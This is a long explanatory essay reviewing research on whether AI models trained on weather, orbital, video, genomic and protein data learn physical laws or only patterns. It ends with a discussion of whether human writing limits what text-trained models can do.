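The answer matters even more for estimating how often disasters happen. Some researchers want AI models to generate thousands of years of artificial weather, to better estimate the frequency of events too rare for a 40-year record. If the models can't produce storms stronger than those they learned from, the extra years will add little information about the worst ones. Sun and colleagues suggest adding storms from physics-based models to the training data, for instance by repeatedly copying and continuing simulations that are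 heading towards an extreme. The AI model would then learn its most extreme weather from equations people wrote, because no instrument has recorded such storms.

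## Do models of motion and video learn laws or patterns?

FourCastNet, trained without strong cyclones, learned how ordinary storms behave but not a rule that also holds for stronger ones. Researchers can more easily test whether a model can learn such a rule with moving balls and planets, because they know the exact laws of motion and can choose which cases to leave out of the training data.

For practical purposes, a model has learned a law if it predicts correctly for speeds, masses or combinations of objects that were not in its training data, or if it adapts to a new task as someone who knew the law would. A model that does neither has learned a pattern, even if its predictions are accurate on cases like those it was trained on.

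Accuracy on familiar cases can't separate the two. Suppose a model has seen balls rolling at constant speeds from 1 to 4 metres per second, in steps of 0.01. It could predict a ball's next position with the rule

$$x_{t+1}=2x_t-x_{t-1}$$

which repeats the ball's last movement. Or it could find the most similar ball in its training data and copy that ball's speed. For a ball rolling at 2.503 metres per second, the copied speed is wrong by only 0.003. For a ball rolling at 6, the rule is still exact, but the copied speed is 4.

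### Orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a model that predicts orbits can adapt to other questions about gravity. They used Newton's laws to simulate 10 million solar systems and recorded the positions of each sun and its planets at regular intervals. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots, to predict the next position. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position in solar systems it had not seen.

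Someone who knew Newton's law could also work out the force on each planet, which is proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the sun and $r$ is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues trained the model further to output forces, giving it the true values for 1% of the points on orbits in our solar system. Its predictions for the other points were poor.

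They then trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used software to search for a formula that matched its predictions. The software found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was close to Newton's. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of $m_1$. The software found the correct law every time for a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

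The comparison may be partly unfair. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so a model given only positions can hardly infer it, whereas the comparison model received the mass as input. But missing masses don't explain why three of the five formulas leave out distance.

An experiment with the board game Othello suggests that such models learn what helps them predict the next step instead of the underlying laws. Vafa and colleagues trained models on lists of moves and then had them reconstruct the board. The reconstructed board was often wrong, yet it frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The models had learned enough about the board to predict the next move, which was all their pretraining rewarded.

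### From Kepler to Newton

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the orbit model's failure to the way it received its data. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 numbered bins, and the model started with no information about which bins were next to each other. Even after 20 billion tokens of training, its internal map of space was so distorted that a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. Without a good map, a model can't work out distances, let alone forces. In a simpler test with waves, doubling the number of bins increased the data needed to learn an equally good map by a factor of about 2.2.

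One solution is to give the model coordinates as ordinary numbers instead of bins. Vafa's team had tried this and got worse results, probably because small errors build up when a model predicts from its own earlier predictions. Liu and colleagues made the model less sensitive to such errors by adding random noise to the positions during training. Ordinary numbers then worked better than bins for every amount of data they tried.

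Their last change was to limit how many past positions the model could use. Over a short time step $\Delta t$, Newton's law gives the next position from only the latest two:

$$\vec r_{t+1}\approx2\vec r_t-\vec r_{t-1}-\frac{GM\,\vec r_t}{|\vec r_t|^3}\,\Delta t^2$$

Here $\vec r$ is the planet's position relative to the sun, $M$ is the sun's mass and $G$ is the gravitational constant. The first two terms are the rule for the rolling ball, and the third is the pull of gravity. When the model was given a long history of positions, it fitted an ellipse to them and continued it, much as Kepler described orbits as ellipses before Newton explained them. When it was given only the most recent positions, it learned to represent the gravitational force internally.

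This shows that an ordinary transformer can learn something like Newton's law from positions alone. But the simulated planets all orbited the same sun, and the researchers knew which law they were looking for. They shortened the history because Newton's equation doesn't need a long one. In a system with unrecorded variables, a long history may be the only way to infer what is missing, so shortening it could make a model worse.

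### Balls outside the training range

The problem is harder for video models, because they have to find the objects as well as the law. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (2024), Kang, Yue and colleagues trained models on simulated clips of balls that rolled at constant speed, collided or fell in an arc. The models received the first three frames, which are enough to work out a ball's speed, and generated the rest.

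For rolling balls within the training range, the best model's average speed error was 0.012, which is almost perfect because the software that measured speeds had an error of 0.010 even on the original clips. For balls whose speed or size was outside the range, the same model's error was 0.427. Neither increasing the training set from 30,000 clips to 3 million nor making the model larger reliably reduced this error.

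Kang and colleagues concluded that the models copied the closest training example. After training on fast balls that moved in both directions, a model sometimes made a slow ball reverse direction, which no law of motion allows. After training on red balls and blue squares, a model turned a red square into a ball, so it matched examples by colour before shape.

The models did better with new combinations of familiar objects. Kang and colleagues simulated scenes in which a red ball and four of eight kinds of object fell and collided, which allows 70 combinations. When the training data included 6 combinations, 67% of the videos generated for unfamiliar combinations looked physically implausible, compared with 10% when it included 60. The larger training set also had ten times as many clips, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from variety.

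Models have remained weak outside their training range. In November 2026, *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* reported on the same broad type of model, trained to draw shapes of a given size, position, rotation or number. The models could draw shapes with values only slightly beyond those in their training data. When prompted for a circle at a position outside that range, a model sometimes drew several circles.

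The results in *ViDecide* (2026) are more encouraging. Its video models learned from puzzles such as Sokoban, in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. The Sokoban puzzles had at most three boxes in training and four or five in testing. A second type of puzzle was tested on larger boards than any in training. Models that generated all of a video's frames together solved almost none of these larger puzzles, while models that generated one frame at a time solved 32–51%. Further training raised this to 38–74%.

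As with the orbits, models did better when they had to work out each step from what came before. But a push looks much the same in a five-box puzzle as in a three-box one, so these puzzles test whether a model can combine familiar steps, which Kang's models could also learn to do. They don't test whether it can handle an unfamiliar speed.

### Surprise at impossible events

Psychologists study what infants know about physics by showing them impossible events, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out, and measuring how long they look. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) adapted this method for V-JEPA, a video model from Meta. One network in V-JEPA turns video into a compact summary, and a second predicts the summary of a hidden part of the video rather than its pixels. The two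 networks train together, so the summary can leave out unpredictable detail.

The researchers showed V-JEPA pairs of nearly identical clips, one of them physically impossible, and measured how far each clip departed from the model's prediction, expecting a larger error for the impossible one. V-JEPA identified the impossible clip in 98% of pairs on a test called IntPhys, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel, where guessing gives 50%. A model that predicted pixels scored close to chance, as did two chatbots from 2024 that could accept video input. Versions of V-JEPA trained on only 128 hours of video still did better than chance.

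This is good evidence that a model can learn from video alone that objects persist and keep their shape. The scores are somewhat inflated, because for each model and property the researchers used whichever length of preceding video gave the best result.

V-JEPA was much weaker on events that depend on exact motion. A smaller version was no better than untrained networks at spotting impossible collisions or objects passing through each other. A model can detect that a ball failed to reappear without being able to calculate when it should have. V-JEPA's predictions generalize to unfamiliar scenes, but a model can pass tests like the missing ball without having learned a law of motion.

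### Veo 3 and the newest physics scores

Video generators have to produce the whole event. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Veo 3 a starting picture and a written instruction for each of 62 kinds of task, without training it on any of them. It could outline objects, complete symmetrical patterns and show a circle moving through a maze. With ten attempts at each 5 × 5 maze, Veo 3 solved 78%, compared with 14% for Veo 2, released months earlier.

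Veo 3 also generated plausible videos of burning paper, floating objects and things falling through air. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, judged these tasks by eye, using a dozen videos for each, and did not measure speeds or forces. A language model rewrites the instructions before Veo receives them, and it probably solved some tasks itself, such as Sudoku. However, the researchers found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably solve the mazes from the picture alone.

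Human habits can affect how well a video model performs. Veo 3 coloured in separate objects more accurately when the instruction specified a green background instead of a white one. Wiedemer and colleagues suggest this comes from the widespread use of green screens in film-making.

In early 2025, *PISA Experiments* reported that video models usually got even the path of a falling object wrong. *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) gives newer scores, from a corrected version of an earlier test based on 66 real experiments, such as toppling dominoes. Each model receives a still picture and a description of the set-up, then generates the next five seconds of video. The score measures how well the movement and the pixels match a real recording. A score of 100 means the generated video matches that recording at least as well as a second recording of the same experiment does.

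| Model | Overall score | Where things move | Where and when they move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine Video | 34.8 | 52.7 | 21.4 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 33.4 | 47.1 | 26.9 |
| Wan 2.2 | 32.2 | 51.1 | 20.5 |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 29.1 | 40.4 | 22.0 |
| Sora 2 | 26.5 | 37.3 | 27.0 |
| P-Video | 25.3 | 38.6 | 16.4 |

All six models predicted where things move better than when they move, as one would expect from models that have learned what usually happens but can't calculate how fast it happens. But a still picture doesn't show how fast anything is moving, so part of the timing error may be unavoidable. The test also penalizes plausible outcomes that differ from the recording, and it doesn't check whether energy or momentum is conserved.

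The scores depend on more than physics. Sora 2 averaged 15.7 with the original descriptions and 26.5 with better ones, largely because the new wording reduced unwanted camera movement. In October 2025, a single run of Sora 2 with the original descriptions scored 40.6, higher than any model in the table. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but no model comes close to reproducing the experiments.

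### Video pretraining against language pretraining

A model can fall short of learning laws and still gain more from video than it would from text. Acuaviva, Davtyan and colleagues tested this in *Rethinking Visual Intelligence* (2025), a controlled comparison presented in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. For most tasks they used CogVideoX1.5, a video model with 5 billion parameters, and Qwen3, a language model with 4 billion. They froze both models, added small trainable modules of the same kind to each, and gave them the same examples, with each puzzle presented as pictures to the video model and as text to the language model.

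One test was ARC-AGI, coloured-grid puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples. With two attempts per puzzle, the video model solved 16.75% and the language model 8%. Much larger language models had already done better. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 21% with one attempt, compared with 12.5% for the video model.

The video model's advantage was clearest in route planning. After 300 examples of finding the shortest path between two points, it drew a connected path in 94% of tests, compared with 53% for the language model. With 3,000 examples, the language model reached about 80%. The video model also adapted faster when trained on small mazes and tested on larger ones.

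The language model did better at finding checkmate in one move, probably because people have written so much about chess. The two models were about equal on one-dimensional cellular automata like those Finzi and colleagues used to study epiplexity. The video model needed far fewer examples on two-dimensional automata, where neighbouring cells are also neighbours in the picture.

These results support the idea that models learn reusable expectations about space and change from video. But the models differed in both their pretraining and the format of their puzzles, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Writing a grid as a line of text obscures which cells are above one another, which would handicap a language model whatever it had learned. The amount of pretraining data and computing power also differed. Every task was a grid puzzle, so the results provide little evidence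 about how models handle falling objects or flowing water.

### From one simulated system to another

Polymathic AI expects models of physics to transfer across fields. Its leader, Shirley Ho, compared this to learning languages, telling Tompa, "If you know seven languages, then the eighth is easy to pick up." Different physical systems do share processes, such as the drifting and spreading seen in smoke on a breeze.

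*Multiple Physics Pretraining for Physical Surrogate Models* (2023), an early version of the study by McCabe and colleagues, tested this example in its simplest form. The researchers trained a model on 100,000 simulations of drifting and 100,000 of spreading, but none that combined the two. The model then learned the combination from far fewer examples than a model without this pretraining.

Pretraining helped less on other tasks. Pretraining on several kinds of system cut the error in estimating the force driving a fluid from 0.43 to 0.20. For the strength of buoyancy, the pretrained model's error was 0.78, no better than giving the same answer every time. The model without pretraining also failed at this, so the network's design may be the cause.

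In 2026, Polymathic AI tested the effect of pretraining a tokeniser, the component that compresses simulated fields before a larger network predicts what happens next (Sotoudeh, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, *On the Value of Tokeniser Pretraining in Physics Foundation Models*). The models, built partly on the design of Walrus, were trained to predict the flow of a compressible gas. Pretraining the tokeniser on the same gas simulations reduced the error early in training by 64% compared with no pretraining. Pretraining it on three other systems reduced that error by 19%, and this advantage mostly disappeared as training continued.

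When the researchers froze most of the tokeniser pretrained on other systems, the error was 46% higher than with no pretraining. The tokeniser's compression evidently suited those systems and not the gas. However, the tokeniser held only 5 million of the model's 105 million parameters, and the larger network was always trained from scratch, so the experiment doesn't show how well a full model such as Walrus transfers what it has learned about motion.

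Even a large gain on a new system doesn't prove that a model has learned a law. *With a feel for physics, AI models simulate a wider range* (Shipps, 2026) describes GeoPT, a method from MIT and Tsinghua University. Its models were pretrained on 1.3 million simulated samples in which tiny spheres fly towards a three-dimensional shape and stick where they hit it. After this pretraining, the models needed 60% less labelled data to learn how air and waves act on a boat's hull.

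Air and water flow around a hull instead of stopping where they first touch it, so the models can't have learned the laws of fluid flow from the spheres. They probably learned something about geometry, such as which parts of a shape are exposed from a given direction. That is useful for many physical problems and may also explain part of the gain in other transfer experiments.

### People use patterns too

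Most people would also fail a strict test of whether they have learned a law. When psychologists ask students to draw the path of a ball leaving a curved tube, many draw a curved path, although the ball travels straight. Kang and colleagues note that scientists took centuries to formulate Newton's laws, while even a child can predict everyday events by combining past experiences. Some of V-JEPA's mistakes also resemble people's. On IntPhys, both the model and people did worse when the impossible event happened behind an obstacle, and their errors in those scenes were correlated.

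This is a fair objection to calling video models useless. A robot that clears tables needs to handle new arrangements of cups and plates, not cups moving at ten times the usual speed. But the objection doesn't make a model safer to use outside its training range. Unlike a model trained only on video, people can also look up the physical law when their intuition fails.

Another objection is that the models need the right variables, not more data. If a ball's position is a single number, the rule for constant speed is one line of arithmetic and works at any speed. In a video, position is spread over thousands of pixels. *Programmatic Video Prediction Using Large Language Models* (2025) uses variables of the first kind and has a language model write programs that predict the video. On Kang's tests outside the training range, this method was more accurate with 10 or 100 clips than any video model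 trained on up to 3 million. However, its variables probably came from what people have written about physics.

Robot experiments support the same conclusion. The robot model in *FloMo* (2026) predicts how points move in three-dimensional space. It succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts at pulling a string, an action that appeared in its training data only in videos of people. None of the competing models succeeded in more than 1 in 10. *FloMo* reports that the competing models that predicted pixels depended on how particular scenes looked. The number of trials is small, but V-JEPA's lead over the pixel-predicting model is consistent with this explanation.

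More data from the same range cannot, even in principle, be enough to identify the right law, because different laws can agree within that range. Newton's and Einstein's laws of motion give almost identical predictions at everyday speeds and very different ones near the speed of light. Choosing between such laws therefore requires something besides the data. Solomonoff induction gives more weight to shorter programs. In the experiments that came closest to finding a physical law, people who already knew the physics, or a language model trained on their writing, guided the choice by selecting the variables.

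## Genomes and proteins: learning from the products of evolution

Researchers could check models of orbits against a known law, but nobody has an equation that determines whether a mutation will cause disease. They can instead check a genome model against laboratory experiments that make thousands of versions of a gene, each with a different mutation, and measure how well each one works. These experiments test whether the model has learned which sequences function or only which ones are common.

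Sequence models learn only from sequences that survived and were sampled, so how common a sequence is doesn't always show how well it functions. Harmful mutations become rare because their carriers leave fewer descendants. But a harmless mutation can also be missing from the databases because it never happened, its carriers died out by chance, or nobody sequenced them. Sequences can also be similar because of shared ancestry. Humans and chimpanzees have nearly identical versions of most proteins mainly because the two species separated recently, not because every part of every protein is essential.

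These influences show up in protein language models, which learn to predict the next amino acid in a protein or one that has been hidden. *Protein language models are biased by unequal sequence sampling* reports that species alone explained 26% to 69% of the variation in the probabilities these models gave to sequences, after controlling for protein type. The bias seems to reflect the databases' focus on a few well-studied organisms.

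### How Evo 2 scores a mutation

The Arc Institute's Evo 2 predicts the next letter of DNA from up to a million earlier letters. It comes in versions with 7 billion and 40 billion parameters, and the larger one learned from 9.3 trillion letters. To judge a mutation, researchers compare the probabilities that Evo 2 gives to the DNA with and without it. *New insights into neurodevelopmental disorders by whole genome sequencing of 100 families* used these steps:

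1. Take a stretch of 8,000 letters from the human reference genome, centred on the mutation.
2. Make a copy that contains the mutation.
3. Add up the logarithms of the probabilities that Evo 2 gives to each letter, separately for the two versions.
4. Do the same for the opposite strand of the DNA, which runs in the other direction, and average the results.
5. Subtract the total for the reference from the total for the mutated copy.

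$$\Delta=\log_2 P(\text{mutated})-\log_2 P(\text{reference})$$

A strongly negative score means that the mutation makes the sequence much less probable. Suppose Evo 2 gives a probability of 0.90 to the usual letter, G, and 0.01 to the mutation, T. The swap lowers the score by 6.5 bits, and if it also makes the following letters less probable by 2 bits in total, the score is −8.5. If the two probabilities were 0.3 and 0.2 instead, the swap would lower the score by only 0.6 bits. The calculation uses no information about disease and relies on the assumption that evolution has removed most changes to DNA that matters.

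In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues found that the scores match a lot of known biology, though nobody had labelled any of it in the training data. Mutations in the signal that starts a gene sharply lowered the probability Evo 2 gave the sequence. Changes to the third letter of a three-letter codon, which often leave the protein unchanged, had less effect. Evo 2 had also learned that some single-celled organisms called ciliates use a different signal to end their genes, although it needed 4,000 to 8,000 letters of context to recognise that a sequence came from a ciliate.

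Brixi and colleagues then tested Evo 2 on human mutations from ClinVar, a public archive of mutations that laboratories have classified as harmful or harmless. On single-letter changes in protein-coding DNA, the two versions of Evo 2 came fourth and fifth, behind AlphaMissense, ESM-1b and GPN-MSA. The Evo 2 models did best on insertions and deletions and on mutations outside the coding regions, which some of the specialised models can't score. GPN-MSA, developed by Benegas, Albors and colleagues, takes only a few hours to train because its input is matching DNA from many species that has already been aligned. For this task, comparing DNA from well-chosen related species can apparently make up for a great deal of general training.

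Evo 2 also did well at predicting the effects of 3,893 single-letter changes that a laboratory had measured in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer. It beat every other model on coding and noncoding changes combined. Brixi and colleagues improved on this by training a classifier on Evo 2's internal representations and some of the BRCA1 measurements. The classifier's AUROC on the remaining mutations was 0.95. This is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful mutation gets a worse score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. *EVEE* later reported 0.997 for a similar classifier on 833,000 ClinVar mutations. But both classifiers learned from labels, and ClinVar's labels are human judgements that sometimes rely on how well evolution has conserved a position, so they aren't fully independent of what Evo 2 learned.

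Some of the accuracy comes from telling obviously disruptive kinds of mutation from mild ones. The Arc Institute's review of Evo 2's first year describes a test on farm animals in which the AUROC was 0.921 overall but 0.844 when the harmful and harmless mutations were of the same types. *Beyond the Black Box* examined a gene linked to a blood-vessel disorder, and the smaller Evo 2 model reached 0.797 without labels. On 39 mutations that several programs had scored, it reached 0.708, compared with 0.935 for AlphaMissense. The sample is small and comes from one gene, but the result is consistent with Evo 2's weaker ranking on coding changes.

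Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect humans out of its training data, and the model's scores had no correlation with the measured effects of mutations in those viruses' proteins. Viral proteins follow the same chemistry as other proteins, so some of Evo 2's skill should have carried over to them if it had learned general rules for how proteins work.

### Why a perfect model of sequences can misjudge fitness

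There is a theoretical reason to use probability as a measure of fitness. In simple models of evolution, if a lineage evolves for long enough under constant conditions, the chance of finding it at sequence $x$ approaches

$$p_\infty(x)=\frac{1}{Z}e^{\beta f(x)}$$

where $f(x)$ is the logarithm of the sequence's fitness, $\beta$ is a positive constant and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The difference between two sequences' log-probabilities is then $\beta$ times the difference in their log-fitness, which is what a mutation score is supposed to measure.

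But real lineages haven't evolved for long enough to lose all trace of their ancestors. In *Non-identifiability and the Blessings of Misspecification in Models of Molecular Fitness*, Weinstein, Amin and colleagues (2022) show that a perfect model of the observed sequences can therefore be a poor model of fitness. One of their examples has two harmless mutations. An ancestor has the sequence ab. One descendant changes a to A, and later one of *its* descendants changes b to B. All four combinations are equally fit, but aB never arose. If the three existing versions are equally common, two models would give these probabilities:

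| Sequence | Perfect model of the data | Model that treats each site separately | If only fitness mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Ab | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| AB | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| aB | 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The perfect model treats aB as impossible, as if it were lethal. The cruder model fits the data worse but correctly allows aB, because it assumes that the sites don't affect each other. That assumption happens to be true of fitness here, but if A and B did interact, the cruder model could be badly wrong.

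When two sequences resemble each other and differ from a third, they may have a recent common ancestor, or both may be near a peak of fitness. Weinstein and colleagues prove that even infinitely many sequences can't settle which explanation is right, as long as the order in which they are listed carries no information. A theorem by Bruno de Finetti implies that such a collection looks exactly like independent draws from a single distribution, and some fitness function could always produce that distribution without shared ancestry. Only further assumptions or other evidence, such as laboratory measurements, can rule out the fitness explanation.

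To see whether this matters in practice, Weinstein and colleagues estimated the distribution of real sequences with a method flexible enough to match any distribution, given enough data. They compared its predictions of laboratory results with those of three more restrictive models. Each restrictive model did significantly better than the flexible method in 35 or 36 of 37 experiments. The evidence was weaker for predicting disease in 97 human genes, where the best-known restrictive model, EVE, did significantly better in 46 and worse in 4. In simulations with few sequences, the test favoured restrictive models too often. But on the real data, the flexible method predicted unseen sequences at least as well as the one restrictive model that allowed a comparison, so a lack of data probably doesn't explain the result.

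### When larger protein models get worse

If better prediction of sequences doesn't guarantee better prediction of fitness, larger models may eventually stop helping. *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this in three families of protein models. ESM2 predicted the effects of mutations better with 650 million or 3 billion parameters than with 15 billion. xTrimoPGLM did better with 3 billion than with 10 billion or 100 billion, and ProGen3 did better with 1 billion or 3 billion than with 10 billion or 46 billion.

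In laboratory tests, about a fifth of the mutations in PTEN, a protein that suppresses tumours, were harmful. The smallest ESM2 model rated almost every mutation as nearly harmless, and the largest rated most of them as very harmful. Their ratings both had rank correlations below 0.3 with the measurements, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relationship. A medium-sized model (150 million parameters) reached 0.55 for cell growth and 0.46 for stability.

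Larger models predict natural proteins more confidently, which is what their training rewards. But a model that gives the existing amino acid at every position a probability close to 1 must give every alternative a probability close to 0, so it can't distinguish positions that matter from those that don't. Across 154 experiments, the model predicted the effects of mutations best when it gave the existing amino acids a typical probability of about 0.3. *Protein Language Model Fitness is a Matter of Preference* (Gordon, Lu and Abbeel) had also linked a model's success with mutations to the probability it gives the original protein.

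Shared ancestry may explain part of this, but not all of it. Hou and colleagues found that having too many relatives in the training data did not cause the drop at high probabilities. Chance also contributes, since five models that differed only in the random choices made during training gave noticeably different probabilities to about a tenth of the proteins.

Several groups have shown that large models can still be useful if researchers don't rely on the raw probability of a single sequence. Pugh (2025), in *From Likelihood to Fitness*, averages a mutation's scores over related proteins, which cancels some of the chance effects of each protein's history. This required no retraining and made the largest models the most accurate. Truong and Bepler (2025), in *Understanding protein function with a multimodal retrieval-augmented foundation model*, instead give the model related sequences as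 part of its input. *Compressing the collective knowledge of ESM into a single protein language model* (2026) disputes that models need such help, and improves them by having several ESM models learn from one another.

Labels help even more. Hou and colleagues note that larger models usually do better after further training on measured mutations. In *Linear Fitness Subspace in Protein Language Models Enables Sample-Efficient Directed Evolution* (2026), the best method without labels had an average correlation of 0.597 with the laboratory results, while a method that learned from 5% of each experiment's measurements reached 0.686. So large models seem to contain information about fitness that is not apparent from their raw probabilities.

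More sequence data may still help. In *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models*, Spinner, DeBenedictis and Hudson (2025) trained models on yearly versions of a protein database from 2011 to 2024 and found that the added data improved predictions, though not every year. Progress from single sequences alone remains limited. According to the *HyPLM Technical Report* of November 2026, a new model reached a correlation of 0.409 without labels or related sequences.

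### Forty genome models compared

Genome models are harder to compare because their developers have tested them on different tasks. *GENEB* (Ledneva, Nuridinov and Kuznetsov, 2026) tested 40 of them on the same 100 tasks, such as recognising the DNA that switches genes on. The researchers kept each model fixed and trained a simple classifier on its internal representations. A score of 0 meant the classifier did no better than guessing, and 1 meant perfect classification.

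Ledneva and colleagues describe the gains from scale as "modest and inconsistent". Larger models tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.57 between size and average score, and the trend was statistically significant in 11 of 13 task categories. But models with over a billion parameters averaged only 0.075 more than those with under 200 million. Among the 36 models trained on suitable genomes, there were 25 cases in which a model outscored one at least five times its size.

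The choice of training genomes sometimes mattered more. In two comparisons of similar models, training on a broad range of species gave scores 0.084 higher on average than training mostly on microbes. The gap was 0.222 for finding splice sites, the places where cells cut and rejoin RNA. Bacteria rarely splice RNA, so the direction of the difference makes biological sense, but two comparisons are too few to estimate its size precisely.

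GENEB doesn't contradict the decline in protein models. Its classifiers learn from labels, which is also where larger protein models keep improving.

### What AlphaFold learns

The related sequences that AlphaFold receives contain clues to a protein's shape. Suppose a positively charged amino acid at position 12 touches a negatively charged one at position 80. If a mutation reverses one charge, the protein may become unstable until another mutation reverses the other. Across thousands of related proteins, the two positions tend to change together, which suggests that they are close in space even if far apart in the chain.

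AlphaFold 2 takes in these related sequences and builds a table of how each pair of positions is likely to be arranged. It then places the atoms to fit the table. It learned which arrangements go with which patterns by training on the Protein Data Bank. It doesn't simulate the chain folding, so it can predict a final structure well without learning how the protein reaches it.

AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also handles DNA, RNA and ligands, the small molecules that bind to proteins and include most drugs. Biologists call it a co-folding model because it predicts the structures of the protein and the ligand together. Evolutionary data helps much less with the ligand, because a newly invented drug did not evolve.

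### Two folds, altered pockets and unfamiliar ligands

Some proteins have more than one stable structure. Lymphotactin, a human immune protein, switches between two entirely different folds. AlphaFold 2 usually produces only one fold for such proteins. Researchers can sometimes obtain the other by giving the model a subset of the related sequences, but if both structures were in the Protein Data Bank before training, the model may be reproducing structures from its training data. A convincing test of whether it can predict a second fold requires proteins whose second fold became public after training, and there are few of those.

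Altering a binding site tests more directly whether a model has learned the forces that hold a ligand in place. Researchers can replace the amino acids that hold the ligand with ones too small to do so, or fill the pocket with bulky ones. The ligand should then move or fail to bind. An article in Drug Discovery World (2026), from a company that sells drug-design software, reports that models sometimes leave the ligand in almost the same position after such changes. A model that calculated the forces between atoms would not put a ligand where other atoms already are. The related sequences may be part of the cause, because they still reflect the original pocket.

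Peter Škrinjar and colleagues built the largest of these tests, Runs N' Poses, from 2,600 protein–ligand structures released after the models' training cutoff, and sorted them by similarity to the training data. According to PREreview, a site for reviews of preprints, AlphaFold 3 and three similar models were significantly less accurate on complexes less similar to those in their training data.

An overall average can hide this decline because most new structures resemble old ones. Polaris' version of the *Runs N' Poses* test, designed for comparing models, has 2,073 complexes. Only 182 of them score below 30 out of 100 for similarity to the training data, while 1,470 score 50 or more. A model that was right on 90% of the complexes scoring at least 50 and on 30% of the rest would have an overall accuracy of 73%.

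Newer results are better when only the ligand is new. *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* tested AlphaFold 3, Boltz-2 and Chai-1 on part of a coronavirus protein. Each model placed more than half of the ligands within 2 ångströms of their measured positions, roughly the width of an atom. Structures of the protein had been public for some time, so the models had good information about the pocket. According to the expert assessment published with *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1-ligand complexes*, the models often placed the ligand correctly even when they got the protein's shape wrong, and they missed rare changes of shape. Co-folding is already useful for designing new ligands for a well-studied protein, but as of summer 2026, Drug Discovery World still warned that accuracy can fall on targets far from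 the training data.

### What counts as new

Most of the sequences and structures that these models handle well are new members of known families. Evo 2, for instance, generated 250 versions of the DNA in mitochondria, the parts of cells that supply energy. Some had the right number of genes in the right order, and individual genes most closely resembled those of different animals, from fish to mammals. These are new combinations of familiar parts. *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* argues that many tests of Evo 2's generated DNA resemble recall tests, because they reward similarity to its training data.

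Experiments with working molecules provide stronger evidence. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) reports that DNA designed with Evo 2 and other predictive models produced the intended patterns of open and closed DNA in experiments. *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model* describes giving an earlier Evo model the DNA that usually surrounds genes with a certain function and having it generate a new gene for that location. Some of the resulting genes worked even though they had no significant similarity to known ones, but the model had still learned from natural DNA which gene functions tend to occur near each other.

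Larger protein models don't reliably generalize better to unfamiliar families. *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models* (2026) finds that larger models mainly improved at reconstructing proteins from human viruses that were already close to what they had learned, and still reconstructed others poorly. Retroviral proteins were among the easier ones to reconstruct because cell genomes encode related proteins.

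Designing a new fold is a bigger step. Natural proteins take only a small share of the shapes that physics allows. In 2003 David Baker's group made Top7, a protein with a fold not previously seen in nature, using software that estimated the energy of each arrangement of atoms. The energy calculation applied to both new and known folds, though its formulas were approximate and partly fitted to known proteins.

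New chemistry can be harder still to find in sequence data, even when the protein's fold is old. In 2016 Frances Arnold's group turned a protein from a heat-loving bacterium into an enzyme that joins carbon to silicon, which no known organism does. The original protein already did this weakly, by accident. Evolution had never selected for the reaction, so related sequences gave no direct evidence of which mutations would improve it. The group found those mutations by making mutants and measuring how well each one worked.

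## Does human writing cap capability, and does physical data raise the cap?

Arnold's group had to go beyond existing sequences and run experiments. Many people think text models face a similar barrier, set by what people have known and written down, and that physical data is the way past it:

1. A model that learns to predict text learns to imitate the people who wrote it.
2. An imitator can't become better than the people it imitates.
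3. Nature sets the values in physical data, so a model that learns from such data has no human ceiling.
4. Physical data therefore raises the limit on what a model can do.

*The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* rejects what it describes as a common argument, that the smartest human writers set a ceiling on what language models can do. The psychologists Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Alison Gopnik have a version of the argument that doesn't depend on imitation. According to *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?*, they argue that language models can't innovate much because they have no direct contact with the world, so they are more like writing, print or libraries than intelligent agents.

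### Predicting a writer can be harder than being one

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) argues that predicting text and imitating its authors are different tasks. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its primes, such as "3,599, 59, 61". The writer only had to multiply, but a model reading from left to right sees 3,599 first and has to factor it to predict what follows. Finzi's team used the same asymmetry when they put the final chess board before the moves.

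Ordinary text contains many milder cases. The results section of a scientific paper reports the outcome of an experiment, so predicting it from the methods section can take more knowledge than the scientists had when they started. Writers may spend days revising a paragraph that a model has to predict one token at a time, with a fixed amount of computation for each. A student can make a mistake in an algebra problem without understanding their own confusion, but a model needs to understand that confusion to predict which mistake the student will make.

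Training on human text therefore keeps rewarding improvement after a model has passed human ability. Yudkowsky wrote in a comment that this was his main point, aimed at people who believe a model could never need abilities that the writers of its training text lacked.

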